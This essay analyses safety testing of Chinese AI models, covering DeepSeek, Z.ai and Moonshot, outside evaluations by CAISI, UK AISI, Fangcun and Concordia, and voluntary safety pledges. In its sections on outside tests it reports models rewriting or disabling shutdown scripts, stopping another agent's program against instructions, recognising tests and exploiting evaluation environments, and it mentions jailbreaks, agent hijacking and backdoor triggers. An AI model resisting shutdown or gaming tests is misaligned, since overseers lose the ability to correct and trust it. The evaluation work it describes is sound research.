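SemiAnalysis and Stanford can count only the tests that companies make public. Antipov and China Economic Review both note that the companies may have tested their models privately. Yet according to the headline of Antipov's article, China is throwing out its safety rules to beat Silicon Valley. A count of publications can't support that claim about conduct.

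In at least one reported case, a Chinese lab tested its models for frontier risks but published no results. The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025, citing a person familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had evaluated whether its models could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks. The report did not establish which models DeepSeek had tested or when.

This claim rests on one anonymous source, who may have had an interest in making the company look responsible. If it is true, DeepSeek's silence was not proof that it ran no such tests, and the company would have considered these dangers worth some effort when no Chinese law required it to. We still wouldn't know how good the tests were. A serious attempt to draw out a model's hacking skills takes weeks of expert work, while a weak one takes an afternoon, and outsiders can't tell them apart.

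How much silence tells an observer depends on how often companies that test also publish. Take an observer who starts out thinking it equally likely that a lab has tested its model or not. If labs that test publish their results 90% of the time, and this lab has published nothing, the chance that it tested falls to 9%:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09

If labs that test publish only a quarter of the time, the chance that a silent lab tests is still 43%. These inputs are invented, but publication norms do differ between countries. Silence from an American frontier company would be alarming because publication is normal there. Publication is rare in China, so a lab's silence is weaker evidence about that lab, and outsiders who lack other evidence should stay close to their prior view.

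State testing does not make up for the missing safety results either. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, a state-affiliated institute has found high risks in Chinese models but anonymises most of its results.

### The safety report in the R1 paper

DeepSeek did publish substantial safety results for one model, R1, about eight months after releasing it. The paper that accompanied the release in January 2025 described how DeepSeek had trained the model but gave no results from safety tests. On 17 September, Nature published a revised version with a long safety report in the supplementary material.

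The report first describes the guardrails on DeepSeek's own service, which check each user's message against a list of risky keywords. If they find a match, they pass the conversation to another DeepSeek model, V3, which judges whether to block the reply. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without these guardrails, on public safety benchmarks and on 1,120 questions of its own, half in Chinese and half in English. It also tested the model in 50 languages and with more than two thousand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its restrictions.

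DeepSeek rated R1's own safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and rated R1 with its guardrails much higher. Without the guardrails, jailbreaks made R1 far more likely to give unsafe answers. DeepSeek warns that a jailbroken R1 could produce workable plans for making explosives, and that anyone can retrain a public model to remove its protections. It advises people who run R1 themselves to add a similar filter.

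DeepSeek published these unflattering findings about its best-known product, and they concern the downloaded version, which is the one most outsiders can get. This is evidence against the claim that DeepSeek hides everything awkward. However, the tests mainly measure whether R1 refuses harmful requests, and they are not dangerous-capability evaluations.

The date also limits what the report can show about safety practice. DeepSeek may have run these tests before releasing R1 and published the results later, or it may have run them because reviewers asked. According to an editorial in Nature, the referees pointed out that the manuscript contained little about safety testing, and DeepSeek's researchers responded by adding a section on it, with comparisons to rival models. This somewhat supports the second possibility. Either way, the report doesn't indicate that any result could have stopped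 the release.

The episode does show foreigners getting a Chinese lab to disclose more. The referees had no legal power over DeepSeek, but they could recommend against a paper that its researchers wanted in a prestigious journal. If DeepSeek ran new tests for them, they also had a small influence on its safety practice. Their influence doesn't appear to have lasted, given DeepSeek's blank entries for V4 in the AI Safety Index.

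### Why a lab might stay silent

One explanation is that nobody requires companies to publish safety results. Antipov notes that Chinese rules deal mainly with applications, content and the behaviour of AI agents. In September 2026 a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that mentions models deceiving their testers and escaping from isolated environments, but it sets no binding thresholds. The government also wants more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A company responding to these policies would assign its staff to shipping products.

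Publishing safety results is also risky. A Chinese lab that reports strong hacking skills in its model gives foreign governments a reason to restrict it and its own government a reason to scrutinize it more closely. American companies face similar risks, but they can expect some benefit because business customers and politicians in Washington read their safety reports.

The simplest explanation is that some labs have little to publish. Startups with few chips and small teams may test for harmful answers, because Chinese content rules penalize them, and skip the slower work on biology and cyberattacks. Z.ai's admission that it commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 supports this explanation, while the reported DeepSeek assessment suggests that labs test without publishing the results. Both explanations can be true, for different companies.

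The R1 paper is evidence for the incentive explanations, at least for DeepSeek. The company had the staff and methods to produce a detailed safety report, and did so when publication in Nature depended on it.

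## DeepSeek V4 Pro tested by outsiders

DeepSeek published no results of dangerous-capability tests when it released V4 Pro in April 2026, but anyone could download the model and test it. Over the next seven months, American, British and Chinese organisations tested V4 Pro, its successors and its Chinese rivals, mostly without help from the developers. In November, Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, published a long assessment of V4 Pro that DeepSeek had paid for.

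### Government tests in the United States and Britain

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has been testing Chinese models since 2025. In its first report on DeepSeek, CAISI found that the company's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. In November 2025, it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model.

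To test V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) ran the weights on its own servers and gave the model nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Five of them show where it was weak:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
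| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimate) |

V4 Pro came close to the American models on the first two benchmarks, which are public and widely used. It fell well behind on the other three, which DeepSeek had left out of its own report. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro matched American models about two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The gap could arise because DeepSeek picked flattering benchmarks, or because its training data happened to include the public questions.

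CAISI's estimate of the lag comes from a method for marking exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and scales the abilities so that every 400 points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap that multiplies the odds by 10<sup>460/400</sup>, or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

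CAISI's results deserve some suspicion because it belongs to a government that wants American models to win, but a rigged comparison seems unlikely. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to make sure it was running the model properly, and reported that V4 Pro cost less than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. The evaluation covers only capability and cost, so it doesn't show whether V4 Pro refuses dangerous requests.

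The next evaluation, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), added tests of safeguards. It also measured hacking skill and vulnerability to agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Z.ai had reported no results on any of the three. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but none of ten requests to develop a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it.

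CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as a downloaded model, without any filters from Z.ai, but tested the American models with their companies' filters on. This fairly compares what a user can get from each model. It is a less fair comparison of how carefully each company trained its model, because Z.ai may run filters on its own service that CAISI did not test. CAISI also left the model's built-in refusals in place. Anyone with the weights can remove these, so CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse.

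CAISI next tested a Kimi model jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), publishing the results in July 2026 and updating them in August. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven. On a separate benchmark of 41 flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which the best models achieved in about half the cases.

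UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gives it a way in. The simulated network has no defenders, so the result probably overstates what the model could do to a well-run company. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports an AISI analysis that found the gap in cyber capability between open and closed models had shrunk during the year.

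The two governments published their findings a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and four days before it was due to publish the weights, a step it could not reverse. Moonshot could therefore have read the findings first. In late October, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, carried an item headed "Kimi curbs cyber offense". The findings may have influenced Moonshot, but the only evidence here is the order of events.

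### Testers in China

Chinese state bodies test models too, but independent groups in China have begun to publish results that name the developer. One is Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University. In October 2026 it released the results of 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017, a newer DeepSeek model, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Fangcun tested whether the model, when acting as an agent, goes beyond its instructions, evades oversight or improperly influences people.

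Fangcun found the model safer than earlier V4 versions in several scenarios, including ones that tempted it to blackmail. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. With explicit instructions to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In another test, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave it alone. Fangcun blamed a drive to finish the job, which can override caution when work stalls or a shutdown warning comes without instructions.

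DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, computing resources or special access. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public API (application programming interface), through which any paying developer can send requests to the model. It ran its tests between 4 and 25 October, but DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash-1017 only on 17 October, so the earliest tests were presumably of the older models that Fangcun used for comparison. Fangcun was independent of DeepSeek but not of the industry, since at about the same time it was helping Tencent, a competitor, test a new model (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*).

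Concordia AI had also been testing models without a commission for its Frontier AI Risk Monitor, a public platform that tracks how far leading models could help people do harm or slip out of human control. In a report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform in July, and in August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI's commissioned work on V4 Pro covers a single model in much more detail than the monitor, which can show trends across companies.

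### The terms of the commissioned assessment

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) came out in late November. "0813" refers to the model's release on 13 August, when it replaced the April version. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment, but the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. Concordia handled everything from the choice of tests to the conclusions. DeepSeek did not check, change or block the findings before publication, and according to Stan it had agreed to this beforehand.

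That agreement matters because a company that can block publication will tend to publish only favorable reports, and outsiders can't tell how many unfavorable ones it has withheld. DeepSeek gave up that option before it knew the results. But it still chose the assessor, and Concordia has reasons to want more such work because consulting is part of its business. Even if the company doesn't interfere, an assessor can be lenient by choosing easier tests.

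Fangcun, which took no money from DeepSeek, found that a related model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests. Concordia found a rate of 40% for V4 Pro in a similar test. The models and test conditions differ, so the near match is partly luck, but there is no sign that DeepSeek's money made Concordia's result milder.

Concordia used black-box testing, sending requests to the model through an API and studying the answers. Because the weights are public, Concordia could also have retrained the model to remove its refusals and then measured what the model could do. Neither Concordia's assessment nor CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 measured this worst case, although it is the main reason to worry about open weights.

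### What Concordia AI found

The full 84-page report covers 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Sixteen measure what the model can do, 13 measure how it tends to behave and seven measure how well its safeguards withstand attack. The evaluations cover five areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia compared the model with the April version of V4 Pro and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

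Concordia AI rated V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities below those of both the best closed models and the best open ones in all five areas. It worried most about misuse for cyberattacks and in biology. V4 Pro can help people find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own. In biology, it beat expert or other human baselines on some benchmarks, and it may make certain laboratory work easier for people who lack the knowledge. Le Monde Informatique points out that these findings do not establish that it could help with every stage of making a biological weapon. V4 Pro knows a good deal of chemistry but was not the strongest model in that area.

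V4 Pro's attempts to manipulate people covertly were easier to spot than its predecessor's. V4 Pro was also much more likely than its predecessor to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, though still clearly less likely to do so than the other models.

The shutdown test drew the most attention. Concordia placed V4 Pro in a working environment with a script that would switch the model off when a task was done. Without guardrails, the model rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of relevant cases. With guardrails, it did so in 12%. Concordia otherwise found little ability to escape control. The model was limited in its ability to copy itself, improve itself and act covertly over long periods.

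Concordia's tests of the safeguards probably matter more to anyone who uses the model today. V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 under jailbreaks that the attackers adapted during the attack. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the area, with the largest gain in biology. The two ranges do not show what share of the loss the guardrails recovered, because the area with the biggest fall may not be the one with the biggest gain.

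With its guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open models that Concordia tested, but anyone who downloads it has to build their own guardrails. Stan notes that FAR.AI, an American research group, had called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in an earlier test. Concordia concludes that a model with less dangerous capabilities is not necessarily less risky to deploy. This counts against exempting a lab from scrutiny merely because its models trail the frontier, though it would matter less for a model too weak to help anyone much.

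### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model may remark in its written reasoning that a scenario looks invented, and then behave differently than in ordinary use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Vincent Chow, 2026) describes a study of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore. Neo Research used a test developed by Anthropic that puts a model in a fictional situation where someone threatens its goals or continued operation. Within a few months, evaluation awareness in the Chinese models had risen from almost none to nearly the level of American models, and V4 Pro was among those that noted the scenario was probably fictional. Neo Research attributed the rise to the models' growing general capability.

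Both Fangcun and Concordia encountered this. Concordia read its logs for signs of awareness and found them often, especially in the shutdown test and in a test of whether an agent turns against its employer. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports such signs in 80% of the unguarded shutdown runs.

If both percentages describe the same 100 runs, V4 Pro resisted shutdown in 40 of them and showed awareness in 80, so it did both in at least 20. In the 20 runs with no sign of awareness, it could have resisted every time or never. The two percentages are therefore consistent with any rate of resistance when the model takes the situation to be real, which is the rate a user would want to know. Even a breakdown of the runs would not resolve this, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

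It is also unclear whether the 40% figure is too low or too high. A model that recognises a safety test might behave well in order to pass, which would make the figure too low. It might also treat the scenario as a puzzle with nothing real at stake, which would make it too high. Faisal reports that Concordia regards the result as an early warning and cautions against reading it as a direct guide to real-world behaviour. That seems right. The drop from 40% to 12% is somewhat more reliable, provided that the model recognised the test about as often with guardrails as without them.

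The model's awareness of being tested affects the other results less. If a jailbroken model gives dangerous instructions, they are just as dangerous when the model suspects a test. A model could deliberately do badly on a capability test, so Concordia also checked its logs for refusals. It also looked for shortcuts that would make the model seem more capable than it is. V4 Pro sometimes searched for the answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the task, but Concordia found few cases where this worked.

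### Before or after the release?

An assessment can stop a release only if it comes first. Concordia AI's summary gives no test dates, but its choice of comparison models suggests that it tested DeepSeek's August model after release. The description DeepSeek published with the model, reproduced in FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, compares it with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whereas Concordia used the newer GLM-5.3. Concordia's newsletter covered the staged release of GLM-5.3 on 10 September, four weeks after DeepSeek's release.

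So at least the comparison with GLM 5.3 very probably took place after 13 August. Concordia could have started testing V4 Pro itself earlier if DeepSeek had given it a preliminary version, but none of the published accounts mentions one. Most likely, DeepSeek released the model first and had it tested afterwards. Concordia published its findings about 15 weeks after the release, when anyone who wanted the weights could already have downloaded them. DeepSeek can still use the findings to improve the guardrails on its own service and to train its next model.

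Tencent, by contrast, had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun, test its Hy4 model before releasing it on 4 November, according to Stan. Tencent (2026) then promised that within days it would publish the weights and a system card, a document describing a model and its tests. Whether a bad result would have delayed Hy4 is unknown, but Tencent had the chance to act on one before release.

DeepSeek appears not to have paid for an outside test before. The Future of Life Institute had found no public mention of one before the April release. The assessment therefore marks a change in DeepSeek's safety practice, as well as providing information about a model. DeepSeek has not explained the change, and it did not answer the South China Morning Post's questions about the assessment.

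### Testing a model and assessing a company

Concordia's 36 evaluations cover what DeepSeek released, but some of the most important parts of DeepSeek's safety practice can't be seen in a model's answers.

Training decisions are a partial exception. Concordia found the August version much safer than the April one, so DeepSeek must have changed something. It may have trained the model to refuse more requests, removed dangerous material from the training data, or got some of the improvement as a side effect of making the model better at following instructions. A tester who sees only the model's answers can't easily tell which. The cause matters because a company that improved safety by accident could later undo the improvement without meaning to.

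Hidden behaviour is even harder to detect. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. For example, a developer could train a model to write insecure code only when a rare phrase appears, and a black-box tester would find that phrase only by luck. The committee has a reason to stress this danger because it wants American companies to build an alternative to Chinese open models. The same limit applies to American models that outsiders can test only through an API. Training records would help outsiders check for hidden behaviour in models from either country.

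Outside tests of a released model also miss whatever the company uses internally. DeepSeek may let its own engineers run agents without guardrails, for example, and outsiders using the public API could not tell if one of those agents disabled a shutdown script. Nor do tests of a model reveal weaknesses in the company's security. Wiz found DeepSeek's exposed database by examining the company's servers and could not have found it by questioning R1. Theft of weights hardly matters once a company has published them, but it does matter for an unreleased model.

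Another question is who can stop a release. One company might give its safety team a veto, while another might have a chief executive who reads the test results and goes ahead regardless. The two could release identical models for years, until a test result was bad enough to force a choice. DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 addresses such decisions, but an outsider needs access to the company to know whether it follows the policy.

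Anthropic has gone further in giving that kind of access. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, the American evaluation nonprofit, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. People with that access could in principle compare internal test results with published ones, ask engineers what happened when a test went badly, and see who decided to release a model and how.

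Concordia can publish more freely than METR. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, while DeepSeek had no right even to review Concordia's findings. This is surely partly because Concordia saw nothing confidential. A company that opens its records will want to protect trade secrets and security details, so greater access may always come with some limits on what the assessor can publish. Those limits are worth accepting if they are as narrow as Anthropic describes, because a lightly redacted account of how a company makes decisions contains information that black-box tests can't provide.

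The first premise of the argument that labs are out of reach is therefore wrong for models and largely right for companies. CAISI and Fangcun didn't need permission to find weaknesses in Chinese models, but METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic let it in. Even Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

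## The Seoul pledge that both Zhipu and Mistral signed

A company can show outsiders how it decides whether to release a model, without giving them internal access, by publishing which test results would stop a release. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would do this. The signatories included the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, then called Zhipu, both behind the frontier.

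### What the signatories promised

The text appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI laws and policies. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The signatories agreed to:

1. Assess the severe risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
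2. Set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and give examples.
3. Explain which measures will keep the risk below those thresholds.
4. Say what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, they must not develop or deploy it at all.

They also agreed to report publicly on how they carry this out. They may withhold sensitive commercial details from the public but should still share them with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

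The pledge is voluntary, with no penalty for breaking it and nobody appointed to check compliance. It also covers only "frontier AI", meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a trailing company could argue that it has no such model and therefore nothing to publish.

When it announced the pledge, the UK government stressed that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had joined. Z.ai was then the only Chinese signatory. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), the organisers had also approached other Chinese companies. The official list, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gained more names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began. MLex (2025) identified them as the Chinese startups MiniMax and 01.AI and the American companies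 Nvidia and Magic.

### What Z.ai and Mistral published

Neither company met the deadline. Nine days after it passed, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, had not fully kept the promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists both Mistral and Z.ai among the signatories without a framework. In June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from either company.

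The institute's previous edition, in December 2025, had nevertheless recorded Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress. That wording closely matches an answer option in the institute's survey, so the entry may have come from Z.ai itself. In the 2026 survey, Z.ai chose "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The December entry was probably a mistake, since Elmgren and colleagues had found in October 2025 that no Chinese signatory had complied. The institute specialises in such questions, yet it seems to have been wrong about whether a company had published a document, which should be one of the easiest things to check.

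Z.ai's other answers give some idea of why it has no framework. It reports a safety team of ten or more technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as filters and jailbreak defences. It says it has an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, but has not published it because the field is changing fast and the solutions are uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same uncertainty and published frameworks anyway. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, also signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which no leader of the other eight graded companies did. Signing a statement takes little effort, and Z.ai's record suggests that it has more difficulty with pledges that require it to produce a document.

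Mistral did not answer the survey, so outsiders know less about its reasons. When it launched Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, Mistral said it was red-teaming the model (attacking it to find weaknesses) with cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities before releasing the weights. The Seoul pledge also includes red-teaming, but as a separate promise. From red-teaming alone, outsiders cannot tell which result would have made Mistral withhold the weights.

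### The companies that did publish

Twelve signatories have published frameworks, but many of those frameworks also fall short of the pledge. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) described implementation as mixed. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release, that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment against the executives' wishes. These are failures on the fourth promise, which matters most when a test goes badly.

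The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly. This arguably allows even the third version of Anthropic's policy, in which the company retreated from its pledge to pause. Axios concluded in July 2026 that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement.

Still, critics could spot Anthropic's retreat because they had the earlier version to compare. Mistral and Z.ai have never said publicly what would make them stop, so critics have no such text for them. Publishing a framework therefore exposes a company to criticism that the others avoid, and a trailing lab may well have noticed this.

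### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

Seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge on 24 December 2024. The AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, organised the pledge. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, ByteDance's cloud subsidiary, MiniMax and 01.AI among the signatories. Moonshot is on neither that list nor the Seoul list.

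| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources | Name a safety leader and set up specialised teams |
| Testing | Assess severe risks; use internal and outside red-teamers | Red-team before each release; stress reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
| Limits | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
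| If a model exceeds them | Do not develop or deploy it if nothing reduces the risk enough | Outline steps for reducing risks |
| Disclosure | A published framework by February 2025 | Disclose safety measures and model limitations, with no deadline |
| Open models | No specific provision | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" |

The Chinese text also goes further on the security of data and infrastructure. Its main omission is a promise to stop. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show it welcomed AI, after an earlier crackdown on technology companies.

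The Chinese pledge committed its signatories to less, but CAICT followed it up. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), CAICT asked the signatories to report on their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. Because CAICT named these examples, this is better evidence of influence by example than similar wording is. It also suggests that such influence can work without American leverage, since CAICT is a Chinese state body.

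A second round came in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, from CnAISDA, a network of Chinese universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks. Its *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) extended the December text with promises to cooperate internationally and to assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk settings. Elmgren and colleagues noted that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this round, which would be a bad sign if DeepSeek had refused to sign. But the reader who disputed their account replied that the new text was a plan for future work, which companies had not yet signed. The text partly supports this reply. The network's members launch it in their own name, no list of companies follows, and CAICT describes disclosure and testing with signatories as the next step. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence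 that it had changed its mind.

The same reader cited company disclosures from July 2025. These were evidently not safety frameworks, since the Future of Life Institute found none at the three Chinese companies it graded eleven months later. DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul pledge, published its risk policy only in December 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

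### Do the two pledges mean the same thing by "safety"?

Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, saw the two pledges as signs of a "surprising consensus" among developers in both countries. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer thinks the Seoul pledge directly inspired the Chinese one. On this account, Beijing often launches a domestic version of an international idea before joining the international one, so a separate Chinese pledge is not a snub. In 2023, for example, China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the declaration of the first AI summit, at Bletchley in England.

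Singer also argued that the Chinese pledge might become law. The AI Industry Alliance's recommendations and industry pledge from 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If companies in both countries already make similar promises, their governments could build common rules on them. Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul pledge in time for Paris and publish frameworks. Two signed ten days after the article appeared, but neither had published a framework by October.

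Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, disputed Singer's reading in July 2025 by looking at what Chinese regulators require when they ask for "safety". A standard that China's internet regulator released in March 2025 also calls for red-teaming, with a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that each company updates monthly. It lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the December pledge contributed to the standard.

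One set of sample questions for such tests presents efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a threat to national unity. Colville asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from Z.ai and DeepSeek named none and repeated official statements, while Alibaba's named some and added praise for the government's work. So a Chinese company could truthfully report that it red-teams every release even if it has mostly tested whether the model repeats the official position on Taiwan.

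Colville is right that the shared word "safety" proves little. The evidence shows that the Chinese term includes censorship, but it doesn't show that the term excludes the dangers Singer had in mind. The standards committee TC260 prepared its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the guidance of the same internet regulator. The framework warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development may exceed human foresight and control. It also calls innovation the first priority. Censorship and work on these dangers may compete more for staff than for space in official documents, since a team the size of Z.ai's also has to maintain its bank of political questions.

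Common rules therefore have to specify the test. Companies can satisfy a duty to "red-team the model" without testing for catastrophic risks. A duty to measure whether a model helps a novice make a dangerous virus, and to publish the result, would be much harder to reinterpret.

### Does nationality explain the failure?

Mistral's record rules out the simplest version of the nationality argument, that Chinese labs break such promises and Western ones keep them. METR's list of all twenty signatories allows a broader comparison:

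| Home country | Signed | Published a framework | Did not, or only in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | Inflection AI, IBM (in part) |
| China | 3 | 0 | Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | Samsung (in part) |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | – |
| France | 1 | 0 | Mistral |

Eight of the twenty have no full framework, and all three Chinese companies are among them. If nationality made no difference, the chance of this would be

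(8/20) × (7/19) × (6/18) ≈ 0.05

MiniMax and 01.AI, which joined three days before the deadline, account for most of what looks like fairly good evidence that nationality matters. They have had time since to write a framework, but companies that signed so late may have cared more about being on the list than about writing one. Z.ai's failure is unremarkable on its own. Six of the sixteen original signatories have no full framework, so Z.ai, the only Chinese company among the sixteen, would have a 6/16 (38%) chance of being one of them if nationality made no difference.

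The larger gap may be between American companies and everyone else. Nine of the eleven American companies published, compared with three of the six from outside the United States and China. That fits American companies' habit of publishing safety documents.

Being behind the frontier doesn't explain the failure to publish either, because Cohere, Naver and G42 are not frontier companies and all three published frameworks. Cohere's came last in SaferAI's scoring, which suggests that a company can write very little and still be counted as having a framework. Mistral and Z.ai did not publish even a minimal one. Their leaders' views are unlikely to be the common cause, because the Future of Life Institute reports that Mistral's leaders downplay frontier risk, while Z.ai's chief executive wants to prohibit superintelligence.

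Neither company was required to publish a framework, but nor were the twelve that did, so a pledge without penalties can change what some companies disclose, at least when a short document is enough. EU law now binds Mistral, while Z.ai faces no comparable duty at home to publish a framework. If Mistral produces one under that law and Z.ai still has none, jurisdiction will have mattered after all, because of legal requirements rather than any national attitude to safety.

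## DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy stating which dangers it tests its models for and which test results would stop a release. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul pledge, but the policy covers much of what Mistral and Z.ai promised when they signed it. The document summarises an internal framework, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), a bulletin from a Chinese business newspaper. DeepSeek posted it in the transparency section of its website that evening, but it was gone by the next day, as 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news outlet Guancha, showed with screenshots from before and after.

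Guancha gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have wanted to correct something or reconsidered the policy. Ma (2026) still cited the policy in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, published in the Global Times on 8 December, without mentioning its removal. Users had saved copies, so if DeepSeek posts a new version, anyone can see what it changed.

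### From testing to release

The text runs to 12 pages. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, gives the fullest account of it, for the Chinese technology site Zhidx. DeepSeek sets out to manage four "systemic risks", a term it shares with EU law:

- Cyberattacks: whether a model could carry out attacks on a large scale.
- Chemical and biological risks: whether it makes such weapons easier to design, develop, acquire, release, spread or use.
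- Harmful manipulation: whether it could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or a few people who make important decisions.
- Loss of control: whether an AI system's goals could drift until it escapes human control, for example by copying or improving itself.

In all four areas, DeepSeek tests what each model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level. DeepSeek tests tendencies separately because it thinks a model that can deceive people is less worrying if it has no inclination to (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

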